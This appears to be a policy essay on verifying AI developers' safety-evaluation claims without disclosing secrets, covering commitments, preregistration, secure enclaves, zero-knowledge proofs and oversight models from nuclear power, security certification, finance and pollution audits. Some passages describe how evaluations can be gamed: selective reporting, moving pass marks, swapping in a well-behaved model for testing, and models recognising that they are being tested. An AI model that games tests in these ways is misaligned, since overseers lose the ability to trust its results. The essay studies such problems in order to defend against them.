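The ban on misleading statements also covers half-truths. In August 2026, before the listing, Anthropic was less frank in the public version of its risk report than in the private one about how much AI had sped up its research. If a listed company's public and private reports differed like that on a subject that mattered to investors, shareholders might argue that the public version had misled them. The company's lawyers may respond by making the public version more accurate or by cutting it. Liability can make a statement more credible, because executives who deceive investors risk legal penalties as well as their reputations.

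Listing on a stock exchange also affects who can hear a result early. Listed companies may not share material news privately with investors or market professionals unless the recipients agree to keep it confidential, and outside reviewers who trade on such news risk prosecution. Papers in Calcutta could be discussed at a meeting before they were printed. Members of a modern society who heard a market-moving result this way would probably have to promise to keep it confidential and not to trade.

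### Announcing a finding without its contents

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and the companies had reported them to the US government. The companies said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new American standards designed to resist quantum computers. They did not name the vulnerable systems and wrote that they "are not publishing our methods or exact discovery timelines".

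Developers have a strong reason to withhold the details, since even naming a vulnerable system would show attackers where to look. But without them, readers cannot repeat the attack, judge how serious it is or work out who found it first. "Separately" sounds like replication, but the statement leaves open whether the two companies found the same weaknesses.

Readers do have some indirect evidence. The two companies compete, and neither has contradicted the other. Three days earlier, government agencies had said that AI companies' discoveries affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The companies are also moving their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. Such an expensive step is better evidence than an assurance, though it does not show how bad the problem is.

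The HAWK attack that Anthropic published in July was much easier to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone could run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see within hours whether it recovered the keys. The AES result was subtler and needed experts to check it. Outsiders have neither code nor a theorem to check for the December findings.

Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, writes that the people who knew the details were, as he understood it, sworn to secrecy. Other specialists tried to work them out from the systems that government guidance told operators to remove, or passed on what sources had told them. Soghoian feared that panic would lead to a rushed and expensive upgrade. Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity shares soared, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, so anybody who had known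 the contents in advance could have made a great deal of money.

The announcement was still useful as a warning, because an operator can switch to the new standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. An announcement in the same form that there was no problem would not have given anyone else a good reason to relax.

### Scholars and governments kept secrets too

The contrast between open scholars and secretive companies is easy to exaggerate. Rawlinson had studied the Tiglath-Pileser inscription for years before Hincks received a copy. The English scientist Robert Hooke announced his law of springs as an anagram in 1676 but withheld the solution until 1678. The Dutch East India Company made its navigators return their charts after a voyage.

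Governments have also kept mathematics secret. Staff at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had worked out the essentials of public-key cryptography by the mid-1970s, but the agency didn't disclose the work until 1997, and academics who discovered it independently got the credit. Soghoian notes that the US National Security Agency claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the country, and that outsiders know little about what they have done since the Second World War.

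These examples show that secrecy and scholarship can coexist, but the timing is different for AI. Nobody had to rely on Hooke's law while it was an anagram, and his rivals could wait two years and then test it by hanging weights on a spring. A safety result matters most around a model's release, when the developer has the most to lose by explaining it. By the time the details no longer need to be secret, the developer may have withdrawn the model, and then nobody can repeat the test unless the company has kept a copy and gives them access.

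Many of the obstacles, however, fade with time or can be reduced. An unreleased capability stops being secret when the model goes on sale, and an elicitation technique loses its commercial value as better ones replace it. Regulators can clarify competition law, and customers, insurers or governments could give developers a stronger incentive to disclose than to stay silent.

Contamination sets a firmer limit, because a question with a published answer is no longer a reliable test of models trained afterwards. A developer can retire old questions, publish them and write new ones, at some expense. Waiting may not make the most hazardous details safe to publish. The companies may be able to explain the cryptographic weaknesses once everyone has moved to the new standards, but a working recipe for a pathogen could remain dangerous for decades. If a developer reports that its model can or cannot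 produce such a recipe, most readers will have to rely on somebody else who has seen the evidence.

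## Can a result be checked without being disclosed?

The Academy of Sciences in Paris let scholars prove that they had an idea by a certain date without telling anyone what it was. An author wrote out the idea, sealed and signed the packet, and left it with the Academy's secretary. If somebody else later announced the same idea, the author could ask the Academy to open the packet. Pour la Science (2013), a French science magazine, counts more than 16,000 packets between 1735 and 1983. The Academy still receives about 50 a year, according to The Connexion's *France's sealed scientific secrets are unlocked 100 years after submission*.

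The mathematician Johann Bernoulli used the method even earlier. His brother and rival Jakob had challenged him with a problem about which curves enclose the largest area. In 1701 Johann sent his solution to Paris under seal, to be opened only after Jakob's appeared, so nobody could accuse him of copying it. But Johann's solution was wrong, and sealing it did not reveal the error.

Two centuries later, the physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which he detected as a faint glow on a screen. He and others deposited sealed notes to protect their priority. Then the American physicist Robert Wood visited his laboratory and secretly removed a prism that the apparatus needed to work. Blondlot's assistant still reported seeing the rays. Under the Académie des sciences' *Règlement des plis cachetés* (2004), a sealed note establishes only a definite date for any discovery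 it may contain.

Authors also decided whether to have their packets opened, and few did. A scholar could in principle have deposited three rival theories and opened only the one that turned out right. An AI developer that runs many tests has the same opportunity.

### Fingerprints of a test plan

A developer can now make a sealed note with software. A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, which serves as its fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the fingerprint, or to make two files with the same fingerprint. A developer can therefore publish the fingerprint of a test plan before testing and the plan itself afterwards, and anyone can check that they match. Cryptographers call this a commitment. (A rival might guess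 a short plan by trying likely versions until one matched, so the developer should add a long random string to the file before computing the fingerprint.)

Anthropic already lets some claims about software flaws be checked without disclosing the flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes flaws that the model found in widely used programs. Over 99% had no fix yet, so for some of them the team published fingerprints of its files and withheld the details. The team noted that a fingerprint proves only that it had certain files, which "could be empty".

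By 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger of such flaws had 7,349 entries. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, its fingerprint and date stay in the ledger, marked as withdrawn. But the dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the fingerprint. A competitor would want somebody else to date the entries, as the Academy's secretary did. A learned society could do this with few resources, since it would store only short strings and never need to see the plans.

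People who write tests can also use commitments. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published, in *First Proof*, ten questions from their own mathematical research for AI systems to try. They had already posted encrypted answers online, and they released the answers on 13 February. This made it hard to claim that they had changed an answer after seeing what the models wrote.

### Twenty evaluations registered, five reported

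Suppose a developer plans twenty tests of whether a new model is dangerously good at cyberattacks. For each test, it writes a plan that fixes the model version, the tasks, the number of attempts, the grading and the pass mark. It sends a fingerprint of each plan to an outside register, which dates and publishes the fingerprints. The developer then runs the tests, but its system card reports only five, and in all five the model scored below the danger threshold.

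A reader who knew only about those five tests would be impressed. Suppose the model is above the threshold, and each test independently has a one in four chance of missing this. Five tests chosen in advance would all miss it with probability 0.25⁵, or about one in a thousand. But a developer that runs twenty such tests will get five false all-clears on average, and at least five about 59% of the time. With the register, the reader can see that the developer ran twenty tests.

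The other fifteen may have innocent explanations, such as a software failure or results too hazardous to publish. To help readers judge, whoever runs the register could print a plain description of each test beside its fingerprint and ask the developer what happened to it. Readers should treat a missing result with no explanation as a possible bad result. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, has a stricter version of this rule. The auditor sets a total allowance for error in advance, and each audit uses up part of that allowance once it starts, even if nobody finishes it. If twenty audits share an allowance of 5% equally, each gets 0.25%, and abandoning one does not free its share for another.

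Registration also prevents a developer from quietly moving the pass mark after seeing a score. A developer could register the same test twenty times with different pass marks and reveal only the most convenient one, but the other nineteen fingerprints would remain on the register.

The register cannot reveal tests that the developer never registered. A developer could run a hundred tests in private, choose the twenty with the best results and register them as if they were new. A fingerprint proves that a plan existed by a certain date, but it cannot show whether anyone had already tried the plan.

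Such rehearsals are easy to run. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards a number just seen. Vaccaro tried 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other reasonable choices. Some showed a strong human-like effect, some showed none and some showed the reverse. A researcher who had tried them all could register the combination that gave the result they wanted, then run it again and report the result as confirmed. Vaccaro therefore wants researchers to disclose their pilot tests when they register, including how many prompts and models they tried. A dishonest developer could still hide its pilot tests, but it would have to make a false statement instead of just leaving them out.

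Other fields offer some evidence that registration helps. Vaccaro cites a project that repeated published psychology experiments. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. Studies registered in advance tend to report smaller effects and more negative results. This is consistent with registration reducing selective reporting, but careful researchers may also be more likely to register. Advance registration is "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, according to *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026).

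### How a secret model can meet a secret test

An outside evaluator who sends questions to a developer's model normally reveals them to the developer. The mathematicians behind *First Proof* tried their questions on commercial models beforehand, and understood that Google would keep the data for three days and OpenAI for 30. The evaluator could avoid this by running its own copy of the model, but developers guard their weights closely. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) knew of no outside evaluator that had received unencrypted frontier weights in order to protect a benchmark.

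A secure enclave lets both sides keep their secrets. It is a protected part of a computer in which the processor encrypts everything in memory, so even the owner of the machine cannot read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets outsiders recognise the chip's signature. A test then works like this:

1. The developer or the evaluator starts an enclave, usually on a cloud company's machine. Whoever starts it can switch it off but has no other special power over it.
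2. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software in the enclave. Each side compares this with the fingerprint of the software it expects, which it can compute from public source code.
3. If the fingerprints match, the developer sends in the encrypted model and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions.
4. Both sides approve the code that will run. If one side keeps part of its code secret, the software restricts that part to operations that cannot send data out.
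5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result to the agreed people and shuts down. The chip destroys the memory key.

In 2024, Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined tried this, using the small public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset as harmless substitutes. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, of which moving the data and computing the answers took 71 seconds.

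The following year, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at Cambridge tested a larger model, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters (individual weights), on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks (*Attestable Audits*, 2025). Their enclave had no graphics processor, the kind of chip that normally runs such models, and produced only 1.84 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. A graphics processor outside an enclave produced 202, making it about 110 times faster. Running the model in the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, nearly fifty times the $0.12 it cost on the graphics processor. (The team's headline figure of 21.7 times is the extra cost of using an ordinary processor without an enclave.) They expected enclaves with graphics processors to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

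The team also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9% on a graphics processor. A developer that compressed its model for a test of dangerous capabilities might therefore get a reassuring score that did not apply to the model it sold.

The Cambridge design does address a cruder form of substitution, in which a developer submits a well-behaved model for testing and sells a different one. The enclave records the score in a public log, along with fingerprints of the model and the test. Customers then use the model through another enclave, which runs it only if its fingerprint matches the one in the log. This would require the developer to serve its customers from enclaves as well.

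In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first trials to use a company's real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests of a Gemini Flash Lite model. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used hazard prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons that no model had processed before, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers.

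AVERI's test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single Nvidia H100 graphics processor. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown at under 5%, citing a 2023 Nvidia article rather than their own measurements. If that figure holds, the slowdown is no longer a serious objection for a model of this size. They published no safety score, so competitors learned from the trial that the procedure could work, but not how safe the model was.

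The trial also required more trust in Google than the ideal design would. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not collude against them. In the trial, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. Some of Google's code remained secret and outside the restrictions in step 4, and AVERI knew and accepted this. There is no sign that Google abused its position, but a rival would probably insist on a cloud company with no stake in the result. Researchers have also found ways to attack enclaves, including through flaws in how they handle memory.

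The largest models need many processors working together, and Trask and colleagues say connecting enclaves at that scale is their next step. The American government's AI testing centre, CAISI, has agreed to study confidential evaluations with OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

### Proof without trusting the chip

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose you want to prove to a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, have different colours, without saying which is which. Your friend holds one in each hand, puts them behind their back, and either swaps them or doesn't. You then say whether your friend swapped them. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

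A developer can use a similar idea to prove what its model did. It first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. Then it runs the model on a question and uses the record of the calculation to build a proof that these weights gave this answer. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. If the developer had used another model or changed the answer, the proof would almost certainly fail.

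This requires no trust in a chip maker, but building the proof takes far more computing than running the model. Early systems were impractically slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that a 2024 system would have needed 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, not counting the time to prepare the commitments.

Newer systems are much faster. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports a proving time of 130.6 seconds for a model of that size on a 512-token passage. A model with about a hundredth as many parameters took 15.7 seconds, so proving time grew much more slowly than model size. These proofs are about how a developer trained a model, so the times are only a rough guide to how long it would take to prove test answers. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof by model layer so that many machines can work on it at once. But frontier models can be a hundred times larger than the biggest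 of these models, and a model attempting a long hacking task may produce far more than 512 tokens.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a way to save time by checking only selected paths through a model's calculation. An older system took 388 seconds to prove one run of a seven-billion-parameter model, whereas the new method commits to the whole calculation in about 6 milliseconds. But the developer has to reveal the weights on the checked paths.

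Even a fast zero-knowledge proof would not keep the test secret from the developer, which runs the model and so has to see the questions. The method therefore suits questions that are public or that the evaluator will use only once.

### An expert who sees everything

The older solution is to show the evidence to an expert who signs a confidentiality agreement and publishes only conclusions. METR does roughly this when it tells readers whether a redaction matters. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes closer collaboration, in which the institute's experts help Anthropic and OpenAI find weaknesses in their safeguards.

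An expert can notice problems that nobody thought to specify in advance. An enclave could have confirmed that METR's figure of 1.97 for the speed-up in Anthropic's research was less than two, but it took a person to see that "less than two" would mislead readers. An expert can also read the logs, ask for more attempts and find out why the developer abandoned a test.

The disadvantage is that readers have to trust the expert's competence and independence. The expert also cannot forget what they have seen, which worries a developer if the expert later works for a rival. For *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts, including some from the developers, about how to manage such access.

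| Method | Honesty: did the developer do what it says? | Validity: was it a good test? | Replication: can others repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Shows which plans existed before a date and which results are missing | No, though experts can judge the plans once they are public | Gives others exact instructions, once public |
| Secure enclave | Shows that a stated test ran on a stated model, if the hardware and software are sound | No | Lets several evaluators bring their own secret tests |
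| Zero-knowledge proof | Shows that a stated model gave a stated answer | No | Lets anyone recheck the calculation, but adds no new measurement |
| Confidential expert | Can check the logs and question staff, but readers rely on the expert's word | Yes, if the expert is competent and sees enough | Only if the developer allows the expert to run tests |

The technical methods can establish beyond reasonable doubt that a model solved 10% of a set of hacking tasks with one attempt at each, but they cannot show whether a real attacker would make ten attempts, whether the tasks were too easy or whether the model recognised that it was being tested. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that independent evaluators judge whether a test is large and broad enough to support the developer's claim.

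Rechecking a calculation is also different from replication. A thousand people could verify the same zero-knowledge proof and still have the result of only one test. Enclaves are more useful for replication, because three laboratories could each test the same model with their own secret questions, without showing those questions to the developer or to one another.

Developers could also combine these methods. An expert could read all twenty plans in confidence before testing began and say publicly whether they suited the claim. Evaluators could then run the tests in an enclave with questions the developer had never seen, so it could not rehearse the tests in private and register only the ones that went well. The developer might still submit one version of the model after another until one scored well, so the public log would have to include every run.

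Most of the remaining work is administrative. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing. A society could spare each pair of rivals from repeating this work by keeping a standard confidentiality agreement, a set of approved software and a register.

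## How have other secretive or competitive industries vouched for their members?

Readers of METR's reviews must rely on people who have seen evidence the readers cannot. Other industries have worked this way for decades. American nuclear utilities, makers of security products, stockbrokers and factory owners in the Indian state of Gujarat have let inspectors see things they would not show the public. The arrangements differ in who inspects, who pays, what stays confidential and what happens after a bad result.

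### Nuclear power: grades for chief executives only

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The commission that investigated the accident told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", according to *NRC’s Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. By December the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes companies that had each behaved like an "island unto itself" until they saw unsafe utilities as a threat to all of them, since another bad accident anywhere might have closed every plant in the country.

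INPO's inspectors are mostly people who have run reactors. Around 2010 a team had about twenty members. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They studied the plant's data for two weeks and spent two weeks on site, where they watched operators handle emergencies in a simulator and reviewed maintenance, training and the plant's record of correcting its mistakes. INPO discouraged checklists because it did not want plants to aim only for compliance.

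The utilities pay for all this in proportion to the number of reactors they own, and their chief executives sit on INPO's board. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, that the board members "expect us to be demanding of their performance". An INPO executive could be expected to say this, but the institute does have ways to make a bad report damaging for a utility.

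The main tool of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a yearly meeting, where its president gathers the chief executives in a private room and reads out every site's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. Attendance is mandatory, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Around 2010, about 40% of sites had a 1, and 10–15% had a 3 or a 4. The head of a company with a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. In the Claims Journal article, Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear units but was less sure about two of its coal-fired ones. *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* attributes much of INPO's effectiveness to its dealing with workers, managers and executives.

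Insurance adds a financial penalty. The utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, whose staff may read the grades at INPO's offices but do not get copies. The insurer charges less for sites with top grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and would probably risk losing its cover.

INPO has no legal authority, so in its hardest cases it has depended on the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators were sleeping on duty. INPO sent letters, held meetings and inspected again, but the plant kept running until the NRC ordered it to shut down in 1987. INPO then assembled an industry panel, which condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost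 their jobs. The episode made INPO's reputation, but it also shows that INPO could know a plant was dangerous for more than two years and be unable to shut it down.

### What the secrecy cost the public

Plant employees speak candidly to INPO partly because it keeps their comments private. The NRC's inspectors at each plant have to read INPO's evaluations, but under rules GAO described in 1991 they could not keep copies or use the findings as a basis for regulatory action. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold INPO reports from the public. The decision, summarised in ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), protected commercial information that companies gave the government voluntarily and would not normally publish.

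Over roughly two years, the NRC decided about twelve times not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. In February 1990, for example, NRC staff were drafting a notice about faulty settings on a type of relief valve. INPO sent the utilities a report on the same valves, and the NRC dropped its notice, leaving people who lived near the plants without the warning. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices regardless of what INPO had done. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, though in 1982 the NRC had cut back one kind of special inspection because INPO was doing similar work.

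Public Citizen, a consumer group, compared 56 INPO reports and evaluations with the NRC's assessments of the same plants. According to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*, the group concluded that the NRC had failed to address problems INPO had raised in all eight of the areas INPO evaluated. If so, INPO's private reports were franker than the NRC's public ones, which is to the credit of INPO's inspectors but is also a reason not to keep their findings private.

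### Did INPO make reactors safer?

In the three decades after Three Mile Island, automatic emergency shutdowns at American nuclear plants became much rarer and workers received far less radiation. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a persistent critic of the industry, also reported a drop in "near misses," from 19 in 2010 to 11 in 2014, in *U.S. Nuclear Safety Improving, but NRC Withholding Safety Data and Punishing Whistleblowers* (2015).

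It is harder to say how much of this INPO caused. Every American nuclear utility belonged to it, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Over the same period, the NRC was also tightening its rules and operators were gaining experience. Rees credits self-regulation with a large part of the transformation, but the case rests mostly on how INPO worked and what people in the industry said about it, so I would not put a number on INPO's share.

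The industry also had at least one alarming failure. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. An NRC task force concluded that the plant, the industry and the NRC itself had not adequately reviewed relevant experience from operating reactors, although spreading such experience was one of INPO's main jobs.

### Security products: secret designs and shared certificates

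A government that buys a firewall or a chip for identity cards wants to know that it is secure, but the manufacturer will not publish the design. In the 1990s several North American and European governments merged their separate rules for testing such products into one standard, the Common Criteria. About thirty countries now recognise one another's certificates under it, so a manufacturer can have a product examined once and sell it in many places. An evaluation runs roughly like this:

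1. The manufacturer writes a document called a security target, which describes the product, the threats it should resist and the conditions in which customers will use it. It often follows a standard profile for that type of product.
2. The manufacturer chooses and pays a licensed laboratory.
3. The laboratory examines confidential design documents, and sometimes the source code, and tests the product.
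4. A national certification body, usually part of a government, reviews the laboratory's work and decides whether to issue a certificate.
5. The certification body publishes the certificate, the security target and a summary report. The laboratory's full report stays confidential.

Letting the manufacturer pick the laboratory encourages leniency, so the government's review matters. The member countries also periodically examine one another's certification bodies. A product that fails gets no certificate, which can exclude it from some government contracts, but a manufacturer that expects to fail can often fix the product or withdraw quietly.

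The certificates give an assurance level from 1 to 7, which measures how thorough the evaluation was, though buyers easily misread it as a measure of security. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar four-level scale for audits of AI companies. At the lower levels auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they could rule out significant deception. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

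Manufacturers have complained for years about the cost and delay. Microsoft released Windows 2000 in February 2000 and received its level 4 certificate in October 2002, a year after releasing the next version, Windows XP. A frontier developer can replace a model several times in 32 months. Evaluations at that level commonly cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The certificate covered one exact configuration, so a customer who installed a later security fix was, strictly speaking, no longer using the certified product. The profile behind it also assumed that users were not hostile and that attacks would be casual or accidental, which was not a safe assumption for a computer on the internet.

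Since 2014 the member countries have recognised a narrower range of one another's certificates, generally only those up to level 2 or those from evaluations that follow a profile members have written together for that type of product. This made results quicker to get and easier to compare, but evaluations became somewhat less thorough. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019 but still accepts other countries'.

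Confidential examination also missed a serious flaw. In 2017 researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and their colleagues revealed that chips made by the German company Infineon generated weak encryption keys. Evaluators had certified some of these chips at level 5. The researchers found the flaw without seeing the secret design, by noticing a pattern in the public halves of the keys, which anyone could collect. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards.

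### Stockbrokers: a private regulator with public powers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. It took its present form in 2007, but its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, operated under a 1938 law. A firm that trades securities for the public generally has to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules, inspects it and hears appeals against its penalties.

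FINRA's own staff examine the firms, which pay for this through compulsory fees and cannot choose another examiner. Examination findings are usually confidential, but penalties are public, and anybody can look up a broker's disciplinary record in a free database. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member, and a firm that loses its membership usually has to stop dealing with the public. Its largest penalty, about $70 million in fines and compensation, was against the trading app Robinhood in 2021. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI borrows from this model.

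FINRA's record is mixed, and so was its predecessor's. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that Nasdaq dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for many popular shares. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, which kept the dealers' profits high. The dealers' own association had not stopped the practice. In 1996 the SEC censured the association, which had to separate its regulatory arm from the business of running the market and spend an extra $100 million on enforcement.

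FINRA and its predecessor also examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage repeatedly without discovering his Ponzi scheme, the largest in history. Madoff had held senior positions in the predecessor. But much of the fraud took place in an advisory business largely outside FINRA's jurisdiction, and the SEC missed it too.

Another weakness is that firms hire brokers with records of misconduct. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied American financial advisers using public disciplinary records from 2005 to 2015. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and these were five times as likely to offend as the average adviser. Roughly half lost their jobs after an offence, but other firms hired many of them. The findings are unflattering to the industry, but public records made the study possible, and nobody outside INPO could do a similar study with INPO's grades.

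Courts have also begun to ask how much public power a private body may hold. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm under a fast-track procedure before the SEC reviewed the decision.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, so unlike these three histories, it can show what would have happened under different rules.

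From 1996 the most polluting factories in Gujarat had to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. An auditor could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

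The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, around Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 233 of them, chosen at random, came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report found.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
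- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants went on hiring their own auditors. Rechecks there showed that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit, and suspiciously many readings fell just below it. The new rules cut these false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

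The plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants. Most of the difference was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the overall gap, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

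Honest reports did not bring many more plants within the law. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points from a base of 57%, which could easily be chance. The worst polluters made nearly all the reductions, probably because the regulator was most likely to act against them. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases where it found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit.

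The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without rechecks, an auditor could take the higher fee without doing honest work, and without random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still attract business. The trial lasted only two years, so it could not show whether the people doing the rechecks would eventually be corrupted too. About three plants in ten filed no audit in a given year, possibly including some of the dirtiest.

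### Who chooses matters more than who pays

Gujarat provides the best evidence on this question, but credit ratings provide some too. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The agencies' ratings differed more where the one paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

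The industry pays for both INPO and FINRA, but the members fund them collectively, in an arrangement much like the central pool in Gujarat. A single utility cannot replace INPO's team with a more lenient one, and a broker cannot take its fees to a rival of FINRA. The danger arises when the company under inspection selects the inspector and can decline to use it again. Most AI evaluators depend on developers in this way, whether or not they charge a fee.

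| | Who inspects | Who pays | What stays confidential | What a bad result costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Its staff and people from other utilities | All the utilities | Reports and grades | Pressure from other chief executives and higher premiums |
| Common Criteria | A laboratory the manufacturer picks, with a government review | The manufacturer | Designs and the full report | No certificate, and some lost sales |
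| FINRA | Its own examiners | All the members | Most findings, but not penalties | Fines, suspension or expulsion |
| Gujarat, new rules | An auditor drawn by lot, with random rechecks | A central pool | Reports go to the plant and the regulator | Closure or loss of electricity, for the worst polluters |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | Mostly evaluators the developer accepts | The developer, or the evaluator's funders | Model weights, logs and much of the method | Usually criticism |

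Under Illinois's new audit law, each developer hires its own auditor, which was the weakest feature of the old Gujarat system. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

### What AI developers do not yet have

Gujarat's auditors and the engineers who rechecked their work used the same instruments to measure the same pollutants against a legal limit, so a large difference between their readings was good evidence that somebody had done a bad job. But two AI evaluators can get very different scores because one was better at elicitation. If a central pool paid evaluators for agreeing with a second team, as Gujarat paid its auditors, they might learn to copy that team's methods and miss the same dangers. Developers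 would first need a settled standard for how to run a test, or a known answer to test the evaluators against.

AI companies also have no insurer like the nuclear utilities'. An insurer can base premiums on a confidential grade without publishing it, which would suit AI companies. But insurers have been asking governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies, and *Frontier AI Auditing* urges governments to settle those requests quickly. Until insurers cover a good share of the losses from an AI accident, they will have little reason to demand good evaluations and little power to get them.

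No American agency oversees AI developers with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's combination of licences, fines and inspectors at every site. Self-policing can go badly without such a regulator. American power companies once persuaded the federal government to rely on their own voluntary plan for storing coal ash. In 2008 a storage dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

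The hardest part of INPO to copy may be its members' willingness to cooperate. Most nuclear utilities sold electricity in separate territories, so a company gained few customers when another got a bad grade, and could lend staff to help fix the problem. This changes when nuclear companies compete. Place told Gallier that developers of new reactor designs want to protect their intellectual property, and that INPO is negotiating confidentiality agreements that it needs before it can talk to some of them. Oil companies raised similar worries in 2010, when the Deepwater Horizon spill led people to propose an INPO for offshore drilling. They used more varied technology than nuclear utilities, did not want competitors to see it, and feared that joint safety work might lead to antitrust claims.

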